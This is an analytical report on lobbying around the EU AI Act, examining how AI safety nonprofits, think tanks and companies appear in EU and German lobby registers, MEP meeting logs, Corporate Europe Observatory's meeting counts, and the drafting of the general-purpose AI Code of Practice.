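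The AI Now Institute, an American research group, campaigned with dozens of other experts to keep general-purpose AI in the Act. Its policy brief came out in April 2023, 11 months after the French proposal, so it can't have caused that proposal, but it could have affected Parliament, which was then finishing its position. The brief paid more attention to harms that AI was already causing, and it may have appealed to MEPs who found talk of extreme risks unconvincing.

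Another nonprofit, the German centre KIRA, also claims a part in the change. In its German register entry on the law, Lobbyregister's *AI Act* (2026), KIRA wrote that the Act had originally covered only narrow AI, such as driver assistance, and that the centre had pushed to add general-purpose AI. Both groups can be telling the truth, since each describes what it campaigned for. But counting a victory for every group that asked for a change would count the same decision several times.

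ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, too late to explain the French proposal from six months before or the outcome that Politico had already reported that month. It could hardly have shaped the Council's position either, because ministers adopted it a week later, after months of drafting. It could have shaped Parliament's position, because over the next six months millions of people, including MEPs, tried a general-purpose system for themselves, and many would have seen that it mattered without a nonprofit telling them.

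The institute therefore has its best claim to influence between late 2021 and mid-2022, when the exemption was under consideration and public interest was low. It probably helped make the exemption controversial. It is much harder to say whether France would have dropped the exemption anyway, and the public record contains very little about what the institute and French officials said to each other.

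### The parts of the story that Brussels logs miss

Only some of these steps could have produced an entry in a meeting log, even if everyone followed the rules.

| Date | Step | Lobbying contacts that someone had to publish or had promised to |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | Meetings with Commissioners, cabinets and Directors-General |
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency drafts the exemption | Meetings with Slovenia's EU ambassador and deputy, from July 2021 |
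| March 2022 | Tegmark speaks at the hearing | None, although the hearing was public |
| Spring 2022 | Institute runs its workshop for assistants | None |
| May 2022 | French presidency proposes the new rules | Meetings with France's EU ambassador and deputy |
| December 2022 | Council adopts its position | Meetings with the ambassadors and deputies of the current and next presidencies |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | Meetings with rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs |

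The rules were weakest at the two points where the Council changed direction, because they did not cover most of the national officials who drafted and argued over the texts.

The institute did have contacts with national governments. Asked in January 2022 whether they worked directly with member states, Brakel and Uuk named Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands and France, along with "a few other countries". They said work in France, Czechia and Sweden was important because France held the Council presidency, whose holder chairs the negotiations, and the other two would follow. Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, covered national capitals as well as Brussels for the institute.

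At least some of the national contacts were probably about the AI Act, though the answer doesn't prove that they discussed general-purpose AI with the French government. In the same session they explained that they worked on the Act mainly with the EU institutions, and that their work in national capitals was mainly about a treaty on autonomous weapons. But the presidency of the Council has little to do with such a treaty, and the reader whose question they were answering had also asked about amendments to the Act.

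The institute had also worked alongside the governments of France and Finland to promote the AI recommendations in a United Nations plan for digital cooperation. Such a partnership can give a nonprofit contacts and some goodwill long before it asks for anything, and it would not appear in a lobbying log.

Some of its work required no contact with officials. The Future of Life Institute's *About us* describes a website it runs with news and analysis of the AI Act, and Uuk wrote a newsletter about the law. A policy officer could use them to look up an article or follow an amendment without meeting the institute. Its explanation of general-purpose AI could then reach many more officials than its staff could meet, although the website's existence doesn't show how many relied on it.

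### EU lobbying in a German register

Some national registers cover part of this gap. In Germany's Lobbyregister, which covers lobbying of the federal parliament and government, organisations are asked to describe the specific laws or policies they want to change. The institute has been registered there since 31 January 2022. Its contacts are mainly with members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, through direct meetings and occasional events.

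On 26 June 2024 the institute added an item on the AI Act. In Lobbyregister's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), it gave its aim as the regulation of general-purpose AI models. From 30 June to 2 October 2025, the item kept its number but had a new title and aim. In Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025), the institute sought changes to the Code of Practice that would require testing by qualified, independent third parties.

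These items give a clear aim in one sentence, which a row marked "AI Act" in the Commission's log does not. An organisation might lobby the German government about an EU text because Germany has one of the largest votes in the Council and its officials follow how the Commission applies EU law. Brussels records alone would not show that the institute also took its request on third-party testing to Berlin.

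The dates on the items don't reliably show when the lobbying took place. The institute posted the AI Act item three months after Parliament voted on the finished law, so any useful lobbying on the text must have happened earlier. The item on the Code stayed up for nearly three months after the Commission published the Code in July 2025. Neither item gives the date of a meeting or the name of a German official.

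For 2024, the institute declared spending of only €40,001 to €50,000 and 0.08 FTE, or about four weeks of one person's work. That is a lot for four weeks of salary, so part of the sum may have gone to events or to the outside firms or people who lobby for the institute in Germany. The sum may also overlap with the €446,619 in the EU register, because the institute doesn't state whether "EU advocacy" includes lobbying national governments on EU law. Adding the two figures could therefore count some spending twice.

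Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), the entry from 30 June 2026, no longer includes the item on the Code. It lists a treaty on autonomous weapons as the only specific project, although EU legislation remains among the institute's general interests. For 2025 the institute declared €0 and 0.00 FTE of lobbying in Germany, even though it had listed its demand for third-party testing there for much of that summer. It may have done so little lobbying that the figures rounded to zero, or it may have listed the demand without lobbying anyone in Germany about it.

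## Counting AI safety groups together: whom to include

The Transparency Register has no category for AI safety, so any total for AI safety groups depends on which groups the person counting chooses to include. HCSP (2026), a French government planning body, had a similar problem when it studied think tanks in Brussels. The register listed about 700 think tanks, around 100 of them based in the city. HCSP kept only about 20, choosing those that worked on European policy and had a budget above €500,000, and acknowledged that this left out some important ones.

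A budget threshold would work badly for AI safety groups, many of which are small. It makes more sense to choose them by what they work on.

### A narrow list and a broad one

The narrow list covers nonprofits that lobby and say their main concern is severe or large-scale harm from advanced AI. It includes The Future Society, the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI (a British research nonprofit), and the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI. SaferAI and Pour Demain are less clear cases, but the list includes them because their published one-to-one meetings with MEPs were about safe AI, AI reliability and the Code of Practice.

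The broad list adds think tanks that work on AI among other subjects. The Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, for example, has nearly 30 experts and fellows and covers advanced AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. Two older Brussels think tanks, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and the European Policy Centre (EPC), cover EU policy in general. Neither list includes digital-rights groups.

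Groups can also move between the lists. The Future Society says its focus on advanced AI began in 2023, so it arguably belonged on the broad list at the time of its 2022 meeting on strategic foresight.

### The entries

The Centre for the Governance of AI registered on 1 May 2024, after Parliament had voted on the AI Act. By January 2026 it declared three people and 1.1 full-time equivalents (FTE), and its data card listed one high-level meeting. These figures come from an aggregator's copy of the card, not from the register itself. The register accepts only fixed percentages of working time, so the three people must be at either 50, 50 and 10 percent or 75, 25 and 10 percent, and none of them lobbied the EU full time.

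In the table, a dash marks missing information.

| Group | List | EU registration | Category | FTE | Listed Commission meetings | Date of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | Narrow | 11 September 2018 | NGO | 2 | 7 | 23 September 2024 |
| Future of Life Institute | Narrow | 24 June 2021 | – | 3.25 | 7 | Early 2026 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Narrow | 1 May 2024 | – | 1.1 | 1 | January 2026 |
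| SaferAI | Narrow | By June 2026 | – | – | – | No card found |
| Pour Demain | Narrow | No entry found | – | – | – | – |
| ControlAI | Narrow | No entry found | – | – | – | – |
| PauseAI | Narrow | No entry found | – | – | – | – |
| Centre for Future Generations | Broad | Registered, date unknown | – | – | – | No card found |
| CEPS | Broad | 2 June 2020 | – | 3.75 | 6 | Financial year 2019 |
| EPC | Broad | January 2009 | – | – | – | – |

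A group may be registered even if a search finds no entry for it. A LobbyFacts search found no entry for the Centre for Future Generations, but the group's website gives its register number, 286697251151-49.

The table omits two other candidates, Apollo Research and KIRA, because their EU registration is unconfirmed. Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and KIRA is the German centre that also claims some credit for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI.

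Some groups may have little reason to register in Brussels, and an EU total would miss their work in national politics. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* describes briefings for more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year, but the results it highlights are in the British and Canadian parliaments. The group has also begun working at national level inside the EU. Its *Campaign Statement* calls for protecting Germans from superintelligence and names the German politician Matthias David Mieves as a supporter. PauseAI's German branch joined Germany's lobby register on 28 January 2026, according to Lobbyregister's *PauseAI Germany* (2026).

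### How far the total moves

Only three groups on the narrow list have figures. Together they declared 13 people and 6.35 FTE, and they had 15 listed Commission meetings, or 14 without The Future Society's duplicate. Adding CEPS, the only think tank on the broad list with figures, raises the FTE by 59 percent to 10.1 and the listed meetings by 40 percent to 21.

These sums combine records from different years, so they don't describe the groups' strength on any one date. The CEPS figures are the least suitable for these sums. LobbyFacts' *Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS)* uses financial data for 2019, so the entry probably dates from the year after CEPS registered in June 2020. If so, most or all of its six meetings took place before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The 3.75 FTE also covers everything CEPS works on, and LobbyFacts warned that the figure was unusually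 high and might be over-declared.

The Commission also widened its disclosure rules in January 2025, after The Future Society's 2024 record but before that of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Centre's single recorded meeting could therefore be with a head of unit, a kind of meeting that The Future Society's record could not have included.

Money is even harder to add up, because companies and nonprofits report different things. Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists* warns that side-by-side comparisons between categories are "now factually misleading".

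The logs of individual MEPs allow a fairer test, because Parliament's rules stayed much the same over the period they cover. Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara had leading roles on AI law, and MP of the Week has copied both their logs up to early June 2026. From November 2024 onwards, the two logs together list eight meetings with groups on the narrow list: four with the Future of Life Institute, two with SaferAI and one each with The Future Society and Pour Demain.

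The broad list adds four think tanks from the two logs: CEPS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the Centre on Regulation in Europe and RAND Europe. With them included, the total depends on whether every meeting counts or only those about AI.

| Whom and what to count | Listed meetings in the two logs |
|---|---|
| Narrow list, only rows marked as registered | 6 |
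| Narrow list, all rows | 8 |
| Broad list, only think-tank meetings about AI | 11 |
| Broad list, all think-tank meetings | 13 |
| Narrow list plus Anthropic | 10 |
| Narrow list plus Anthropic and OpenAI | 14 |

Three of the five think-tank meetings were explicitly about AI, two with CSIS and one with the Centre on Regulation in Europe. The other two were with RAND Europe, on digital sovereignty, and with CEPS and a public relations firm, on EU-US relations. MP of the Week marks all three AI meetings as "not in register", so a researcher who kept only registered think tanks would be left with only the two meetings on other subjects.

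### Why Anthropic counts as industry

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, presents itself as a company devoted to AI safety. It appears in McNamara's log as "Anthropic, PBC". PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a type of company that commits to a public purpose but still has shareholders and can make a profit.

Anthropic counts as industry here because it sells general-purpose AI and the AI Act regulates companies that do so. When Anthropic discusses testing requirements with an MEP, its own costs and legal risks are at stake. The Future Society may have other interests, such as pleasing its donors, but it has no such models, so a stricter rule for model providers would not add to its legal duties.

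Anthropic's commercial position has also come up in Parliament. White reported in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that the company appeared before the internal market committee on 14 July 2026. The hearing dealt with American control over access to the most advanced models, which affects whether European customers can rely on Anthropic's products.

Anthropic may still agree with safety groups on some rules and disagree with other companies. A researcher counting the organisations that supported a particular clause should therefore include Anthropic if it did. But researchers usually count meetings to compare businesses' access with that of nonprofits, and a company's stated mission is a poor guide to which group it belongs in. OpenAI also says it wants advanced AI to benefit all of humanity. If both companies counted as safety groups, they would account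 for six of the 14 meetings in the two logs.

### Groups that share funders

Adding the budgets of the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society would count the institute's €365,000 grant twice. Staff figures don't have this problem, because each group declares its own people.

The same recommendation from The Future Society and the institute that funds it may not amount to two independent opinions. The Future Society's researchers may reach conclusions that the institute dislikes, but a funder can also choose groups that already agree with it. Companies create a similar problem when they lobby both on their own and through several trade associations.

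The broad list has its own overlaps. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, an EPC policy brief, Torchio and Goodger (2025) thanked experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for their contributions. They welcomed the Code's requirement for external evaluation of the riskiest models, and the institute had lobbied for independent third-party testing. They also criticised the Code's copyright rules at length, so the EPC was not just repeating a safety group's case. Still, if an MEP had met all three organisations about the Code, they would have heard fewer than three independent assessments.

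The register's 10 percent threshold for naming donors often hides shared funders, especially those of large organisations. The EPC says the roughly €3.3 million it received in programme contributions in 2025 was 57 percent of its funding. Its total was therefore about €5.8 million, so its register entry could leave out a donor who gave €500,000. The EPC's website lists contributions above €3,000, which makes it a much better place to look for shared donors.

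The fairest approach is to give each group its own row and add a column for major funders, so that readers can merge related groups themselves. Merging the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society would reduce the number of groups on the narrow list that have figures from three to two, but the total would stay at 6.35 FTE.

### Names, joint meetings and unregistered groups

The label "not in register" is unreliable. MP of the Week applies it to "Anthropic AI" in McNamara's log but marks "Anthropic, PBC" as registered. It marks "OpenAI OpCo, LLC" as registered in December 2024 but not in June 2025, although the name is identical. In its copy of another MEP's log, *David CORMAND*, "EDRI" is "not in register", but McNamara's log lists the same network as registered under the name "European Digital Rights".

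Missing one spelling can substantially change a small group's count. McNamara's meeting with "Safer-AI" is half of SaferAI's meetings in the two logs. The Centre for Future Generations is even easier to miss. DevelopmentAid's *ICFG*, a directory page, lists it under its earlier name, the International Center for Future Generations, and its own *Our Policy Plan 2026-2028* uses both "Center" and "Centre" in the name of its foundation. Searching by register number would avoid the spelling problem but miss meetings that MEPs entered as free text.

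Joint meetings can inflate the total. The very large event that Axel Voss listed in September 2025 included both Pour Demain and SaferAI. If each group's presence counted as a meeting, adding MP of the Week's copy of his log to the other two would raise the narrow total from eight to ten. Both additions would come from that one event, which was about copyright and generative AI, a subject far from either group's main work. The Future of Life Institute's joint meeting with KU Leuven should count as one meeting for the institute, with a note that it was shared.

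According to the EU Transparency Register, groups that really are unregistered cannot speak at public hearings of Parliament's committees or take part in its intergroups, which are informal groups of MEPs interested in a subject. Their absence from the Commission's logs may also reflect a real lack of formal access, because the Commission bans its managers from meeting unregistered lobbyists.

MEPs can still meet such groups. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* describes a meeting in Brussels where its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, asked MEPs to support a pause in the development of superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also spoke, and the Czech MEP Ondřej Kolář warned that AI could do great harm. PauseAI does not appear in the Benifei or McNamara logs, so the count of eight shows no access for it. A fuller count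 would require checking the logs of Kolář and the other MEPs who attended, though these might omit the meeting if the MEPs treated it as a public event.

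## Corporate Europe Observatory's counts of AI Act meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog, published two counts of meetings on AI in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The counts help put the few meetings that AI safety groups had in context. Companies and trade associations had most of the meetings in both. Neither count separates AI safety groups from other nonprofits, so estimating how many of the remaining meetings could have been theirs takes some extra work.

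### How the group built its counts

Both counts of Parliament meetings use data that Parltrack's software collected from the meetings MEPs had published online. Corporate Europe Observatory's February report, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), used a copy from 16 January 2023 with 35,287 meetings on all subjects. Its November report, *Byte by byte* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2023), used a copy from 12 October 2023 with 51,846.

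The researchers then picked out meetings whose title or "related" field referred to AI, artificial intelligence or a similar phrase in any language. The February count also included meetings that mentioned AIDA, a Parliament committee on AI. The method note for the November count does not mention AIDA, so the two searches may have differed slightly.

Finally, the researchers sorted the lobbyists into industry, trade associations, civil society, academia and research, and public bodies, and left the category blank if they could not tell. They relied on public information about each organisation, not the category it had chosen in the Transparency Register, so a business forum that registers as an NGO would not automatically count as civil society. But the results depend on their judgement about hundreds of organisations.

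The search covers AI in general, so a meeting on AI in hospitals would also qualify. However, the group's press release, *Big Tech's last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act* (2023), described the Parliament meetings as being about the AI Act. The first count includes meetings from 2019, before the Commission proposed the law.

### The February 2023 count

By mid-January 2023, MEPs had published records of 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 different lobbyists. The last column leaves out public bodies and unidentified lobbyists to show how the meetings divided among business, nonprofits and researchers.

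| Type of lobbyist | Meetings | Share of all | Share without public bodies and unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 391 | 38.6% | 47.6% |
| Trade associations | 174 | 17.2% | 21.2% |
| Public bodies | 154 | 15.2% | – |
| Civil society | 130 | 12.8% | 15.8% |
| Academia and think tanks | 127 | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| Unspecified | 36 | 3.6% | – |

Companies and trade associations together had 565 meetings, or 56 percent, more than four times as many as civil society. The combined share of companies and trade associations rises to 69 percent in the last column.

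Most organisations had only one or a few meetings. Google led with 28, followed by the consumer group BEUC with 18, Microsoft with 14, Siemens with 12, European Digital Rights (EDRi) with 11 and Meta with 10. Bosch, Huawei, the internet industry association DOT Europe and AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, had nine each.

No AI safety group was in this top ten, so none can have had more than nine meetings. BEUC, EDRi and AlgorithmWatch together had 38 of the 130 civil society meetings, which leaves 92 for all other nonprofits in the category, including any AI safety groups the researchers put there.

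Nonprofits and companies also tended to meet different MEPs. Members of the centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group held 61 percent of the industry meetings but 23 percent of those with civil society. The Greens and the Left, two much smaller groups, held nearly half of the civil society meetings and 13 percent of the industry ones.

This split probably made the nonprofits' meetings less useful. The Greens and the Left had already proposed treating AI systems with no fixed purpose as high-risk, which would have subjected general-purpose AI to the law's strictest requirements. Renew and the European People's Party wanted much lighter duties for the original developers. A nonprofit that wanted strict rules therefore had more to gain from persuading a liberal or conservative MEP than from meeting with a Green again.

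### The November 2023 count

The second count covers 277 meetings between MEPs and lobbyists on AI in 2023, up to 12 October. Industry and trade associations had 185 of them, or 67 percent, though Corporate Europe Observatory gave the share as 66 percent. Civil society had about one in ten, or roughly 28. Adding the totals of 1,012 and 277 could count meetings from the first half of January 2023 twice.

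Of the 277 meetings, 225 took place before Parliament voted on its position in June. The busiest month was March, when Parliament's two rapporteurs proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. MEPs reported 67 meetings that month, more than a quarter of them with four organisations: the American Chamber of Commerce (seven) and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (four each).

Corporate Europe Observatory pointed out that civil society's share of meetings had fallen from 13 percent in earlier years. But if the first count starts with the new Parliament in July 2019, civil society had about three meetings a month both in that period and in 2023, while business went from about 13 a month to almost 20. Companies seem to have added meetings without taking any away from nonprofits, although an average over three and a half years could hide a rise in 2022 and a fall afterwards.

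The November report also counted meetings on AI with senior Commission officials in 2023.

| Type of lobbyist | Meetings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry and trade associations | 84 | 86.6% |
| Civil society | 12 | 12.4% |
| Academia and research | 1 | 1.0% |
| Total | 97 | 100% |

Google had ten of these meetings, nearly as many as all civil society groups combined, and all ten were with Commissioners or their cabinets. The Commission's meetings on AI peaked in June and July, just after Parliament settled its position and the final negotiations began.

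In an interview about the results with *In A Byte* (Narayanan, 2023), Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, called Parliament the most accessible institution for NGOs and said that almost none had met high-level Commission officials. MEPs held more than twice as many meetings with civil society in 2023 as the Commission did, but civil society's share of meetings was slightly higher in the Commission, at 12 percent against about 10 percent in Parliament.

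Part of the reason is that the Commission total contains no meetings with public bodies, which makes every other category's share larger. The omission also exaggerates the difference in industry's access to the two institutions. Industry's 87 percent share in the Commission is 31 points above its 56 percent share in the February count of Parliament meetings, but only 18 points above the 69 percent in that count's last column. Even the 18-point difference is rough, because the two counts cover different years.

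### From 86 percent to 78 percent

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), published in March, put the corporate share of the Commission's high-level meetings on AI in 2023 at 78 percent, lower than the group's earlier figure of 86 percent, and did not explain the change. A press release by the group and two partner organisations misreported the 78 percent as the share of senior officials who had met industry.

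The later figure may cover the whole year, since the first count came out in November and more meetings took place before the end of December. If the group kept its original classifications, at least ten of the additional meetings must have been with civil society or researchers. If half of the additional meetings were with industry, there must have been about 30 additional meetings in total. The group may instead have reclassified some organisations, in which case the fall would not show that nonprofits' access improved.

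Anyone who cites these figures should give both the date of the count and the year it covers. The 78 percent figure is probably better for all of 2023, but only the earlier count includes a breakdown.

### How many of the 12 meetings AI safety groups could have had

The November report does not name the organisations behind the 12 civil society meetings. LobbyFacts lists three AI Act meetings for The Future Society in 2023, but the count cannot include the one on 30 November, because Vranken had already quoted the 86 percent figure in a Social Europe article on 24 November. The count almost certainly excludes the 23 November meeting too, because the Commission would have had to publish it, and the researchers add it, within a day.

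That leaves the call with Werner Stengg on 6 October, which may not be among the 12 either. Corporate Europe Observatory gives no end date for its Commission data. If it collected the data on 12 October, as it did for Parliament, Stengg's cabinet might not have published the call yet. The researchers could also have classified The Future Society as a research organisation, which would make the call the single academic meeting. The Future Society therefore had at most one of the 12 meetings.

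It is harder to tell how many of the Future of Life Institute's seven listed Commission meetings took place in 2023. They average about three every two years, which suggests one or two that year, but it may have had more because the negotiations were at their most intense then. The dates on its LobbyFacts card would show the actual number. The Centre for the Governance of AI registered only in May 2024, so its one listed meeting almost certainly came later.

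A reasonable guess is that AI safety groups had at most three of the 12 meetings, or about 3 percent of the 97. Google alone had at least three times as many. Stengg also heard from the companies. Schyns obtained an email arranging a meeting between Stengg and a Meta lobbyist who had left the Commission to join the company.

Researchers can look for the equivalent meetings in Parliament because Corporate Europe Observatory published its Parliament data with both reports. Integrity Watch EU's *Parliament meetings*, which starts in July 2019, and the dataset behind Utrecht University's *Lobbying in Europe* cover the same period. A search should include each AI safety group's alternative names and stop at the same dates as the original counts. The results will still not match those counts exactly, since MEPs may have added or corrected meetings later.

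### One category for very different nonprofits

The "civil society" category works reasonably well for comparing nonprofits with business, but it is much less useful for finding out which nonprofits officials met. The published total of 12 Commission meetings would be the same whether all of them were with digital-rights and consumer groups, which would leave AI safety groups with no recorded access at this level, or three were with AI safety groups. Those three would be a quarter of civil society's meetings, even though AI safety groups are a small and recent part of civil society.

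Digital-rights groups and AI safety groups also asked for different things. More than a hundred civil society organisations signed a statement against a clause that would let companies decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. The clause was a central concern for digital-rights groups because the high-risk rules covered software used in hiring, policing and border control. AI safety groups concentrated on the most capable general-purpose models. An official could therefore have met five digital-rights groups without hearing about testing models for dangerous capabilities.

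EDRi and the Future of Life Institute did agree on some points, though. EDRi's Sarah Chander complained that Parliament's position covered foundation models only to a limited extent, and the institute also wanted rules for such models. A separate column for AI safety groups would therefore not show who supported a particular clause without each organisation's position on it.

The same difficulty affects the think tanks. Schyns criticised the Centre for European Policy Studies and several academics for taking money from large technology companies while advising on AI rules. But she sorts lobbyists by type, not by funding, so a think tank funded this way would normally count as academia. Some of the 127 meetings in that category may have brought MEPs arguments that suited industry. An AI safety group that mainly publishes research could also be counted there, in which case even a complete list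 of the civil society meetings would miss it.

Splitting the category could also show whether AI safety groups met different politicians than digital-rights groups did. Digital-rights groups may account for most of the meetings with the Greens and the Left. If AI safety groups met more liberals and conservatives, they may have had better access to the MEPs who were undecided about general-purpose AI.

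### Meetings missing from the counts

Both counts predate the rule that made every MEP publish meetings. Only a few MEPs had to do so before then, and even their compliance was hard to track because it meant linking data from several of Parliament's websites, according to Transparency International EU's *Explanatory note lobby brief* (2024).

MEPs' publication of their meetings also varied by country. Transparency International EU's *MEP lobby meetings*, an early analysis, found that Swedish, Luxembourgish, Finnish, Dutch and Danish members were the most active in publishing meetings, while members from Italy, Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Cyprus had published hardly any. A nonprofit that mostly lobbied Dutch MEPs would therefore look much busier in the published records than one that mostly lobbied Greek MEPs.

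Schyns also found gaps in the records of MEPs who had to publish their meetings. Some published them only after she contacted them. The two shadow rapporteurs of the far-right Identity and Democracy group published none even then, and nobody in their group had reported any meetings on AI, which Schyns found hard to believe.

The totals in the two reports suggest that late publication was common. Parltrack's data grew by 16,559 meetings between January and October 2023, but only 12,924 meetings in the October copy took place in 2023, so at least 3,635 of the added meetings were from earlier years. MEPs may have published them late, or Parltrack may have improved its collection. Either way, including them in the January copy would have raised its total by at least a tenth, and some of them were probably about AI.

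It is hard to say which side the gaps favour. MEPs who publish voluntarily may care more about transparency and be more open to nonprofits, in which case the counts make civil society look better connected than it was. Unpublished meetings with assistants probably have the same effect. One assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists prefer to meet assistants and political advisers because those staff do the drafting. The assistant also described how Microsoft could build these relationships over years from an office a hundred metres from Parliament. Few nonprofits could afford that, although the Future of Life Institute ran a workshop for assistants in 2022.

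The Commission count leaves out staff below Director-General who work outside the cabinets. Vranken tried to fill this gap on 25 May 2023 with a document request, *Meetings on the AI Act* (2023), for records of outside contacts with three units of the Commission's digital department. The department missed its July deadline, and he appealed in September. The Commission then missed its extended deadline of 10 November but eventually sent documents. MEPs are not subject to such requests.

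Searching for the word "AI" can miss relevant meetings and return irrelevant ones. A meeting titled "digital policy" would not qualify, even if the MEP and the lobbyist discussed only the AI Act. The Future Society, an AI group, had a 2022 Commission meeting on "strategic foresight", a title that such a search would also miss. In Italian, "ai" means "to the", so a careless search would return meetings on almost anything. The researchers may have removed such mistakes by hand, but they give no error rate.

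The counts also exclude companies' extensive lobbying of national governments. During the final negotiations, Meta sent member states a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of the law's provisions. The German AI company Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

### Counts from a campaign group

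Corporate Europe Observatory calls itself a research and campaign group that challenges corporate influence over EU policy. It wants the EU to restrict large technology companies' access to lawmakers, as happened with tobacco companies in public health. A high industry share of meetings helps that campaign, so it is fair to ask whether the group's choices produced the result.

The researchers may have misclassified some borderline meetings, but they would need to have wrongly assigned at least 60 of the 565 business meetings in the February count to bring business below half. In the Commission count, they would need to have wrongly assigned at least 36 of the 84 business meetings. Errors on that scale are unlikely, especially since so many of the meetings were with companies as easy to classify as Google and Microsoft, so the finding that business had most of the published meetings is solid.

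Google and Meta did not answer the group's questions for the February report, and Microsoft said it was unable to comment. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* collects responses from Apple, TikTok, Digital Europe and others, which rejected claims in the group's later reports.

The group's campaign material is less careful than its reports. In his interview with Narayanan, Vranken put the technology sector's yearly lobbying budget at around €130 million, up 16 percent from €97 million. The report gives €113 million, which fits a 16 percent rise. Vranken also exaggerated when he said that almost no NGOs met senior Commission officials, since one in eight of the meetings was with civil society.

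Corporate Europe Observatory goes furthest beyond its evidence when it infers influence from access. It noted that in the months after the March lobbying, Parliament dropped the idea of treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk, and it concluded that the lobbying appeared to have worked. The timing fits, and the companies had asked for something similar. But the centre-right MEP Axel Voss had objected as soon as the rapporteurs made the proposal, arguing that it would make many harmless activities high-risk. His political group had proposed lighter duties the year before. Parliament might have needed a compromise with these MEPs even if the companies had held half as many meetings.

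### The claim that talk of existential risk helped industry

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that it could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. In the November report, Corporate Europe Observatory argued that attention to this risk helped large technology companies by giving them access to senior politicians, letting them make voluntary commitments about the distant future, and distracting from harm that AI was already causing. If this is right, AI safety groups may have helped the companies whose products they wanted to regulate.

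The argument is plausible, because a chief executive who says a technology could be catastrophic has a good reason to ask for a meeting with a Commissioner and can offer to help manage the danger. In 2023 Google's Sundar Pichai met the Commissioner Thierry Breton to announce a voluntary AI Pact, under which companies would regulate themselves until the law applied. OpenAI assured the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak that it was doing all it could to make AI safe, and in the same meeting asked for "flexibility".

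But neither example shows that a company got a meeting by raising existential risk. Pichai runs one of the world's largest companies and could probably have met Breton to discuss almost anything. "Safe AI" can also refer to problems other than existential risk, such as chatbots insulting users. The report quotes no email or minutes in which a company used existential risk to get a meeting, and the meeting counts cannot show this either because they do not sort meetings by argument.

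The lobbying papers the group obtained contain much more ordinary arguments. Google and Microsoft wanted fewer transparency duties and no requirement to disclose copyrighted training data. Microsoft also wanted to remove references to independent experts, which would have weakened outside checks on its models. Someone worried about catastrophic risk would normally want to keep those checks.

A narrower version of the claim has better support. In October 2023, negotiators were considering special duties for "very capable foundation models", whose abilities might not yet be fully understood. Microsoft responded that the law should cover only the most capable models, which would have exempted the rest from these duties. Attention to extreme risks could have made that exemption easier to defend. However, Google asked the negotiators to reject the top tier, so the company evidently did not expect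 to benefit from it.

AI safety groups used the same risks to argue for binding rules. The Future of Life Institute stated in its Lobbyregister item on the AI Act that it wanted general-purpose models to be regulated, which the companies were resisting. The November report quotes a paper by The Future Society that accuses developers of warning regulators about great dangers while racing to build more dangerous models. Talk of extreme risk did not reliably win access or attention in Brussels. The report also recalls that the ethics professor Thomas Metzinger had earlier asked the Commission's expert group on AI for a ban on systems that people can no longer understand or control, and that nobody took him seriously.

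No AI safety group seems to have published a formal reply. The nearest thing is an online forum thread, *Tracking corporate lobbying efforts to deregulate AI*, which uses the November report to rebut a related accusation, that AI companies want more regulation in order to capture it. The thread lists OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha as companies that lobbied to exempt foundation models. It is a weak source and does not address access, but it shows that people worried about AI companies' power could use the report to defend regulation.

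Minutes from the companies' meetings in spring 2023 would be the best test of the group's claim. The claim would be much stronger if officials agreed to meet because of warnings about extreme risk and then discussed voluntary promises instead of binding rules. If the companies mostly talked about copyright, costs and competition, as they did in their written papers, existential risk probably made little difference to their access.

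## The Code of Practice: access that meeting logs miss

Corporate Europe Observatory's counts of AI Act meetings stop in 2023, before anyone had written the detailed rules for general-purpose AI. The law left many of these to the voluntary Code of Practice, which thirteen outside experts wrote between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. Meeting logs contain very little about this process. For example, they don't show that two of the 13 experts worked for nonprofits concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

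### Three drafts and a final text

The AI Office opened a call for participants on 30 July 2024. Companies, trade associations, nonprofits, copyright holders and academics could apply. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first plenary, held online on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The AI Office also appointed the 13 experts, most of them academics, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and companies' internal risk management, but only for models that pose systemic risks, which in practice means the most capable ones.

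The experts released drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. After each one, participants sent written comments and attended online working group meetings, while developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission received the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months after the AI Act's deadline.

Companies met the chairs three weeks before the first draft came out, in a session that the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced for 23 October. The chairs would ask guiding questions, and nobody could later reveal who had said what. The AI Office promised to share "high-level" minutes with all plenary participants, but not with the public.

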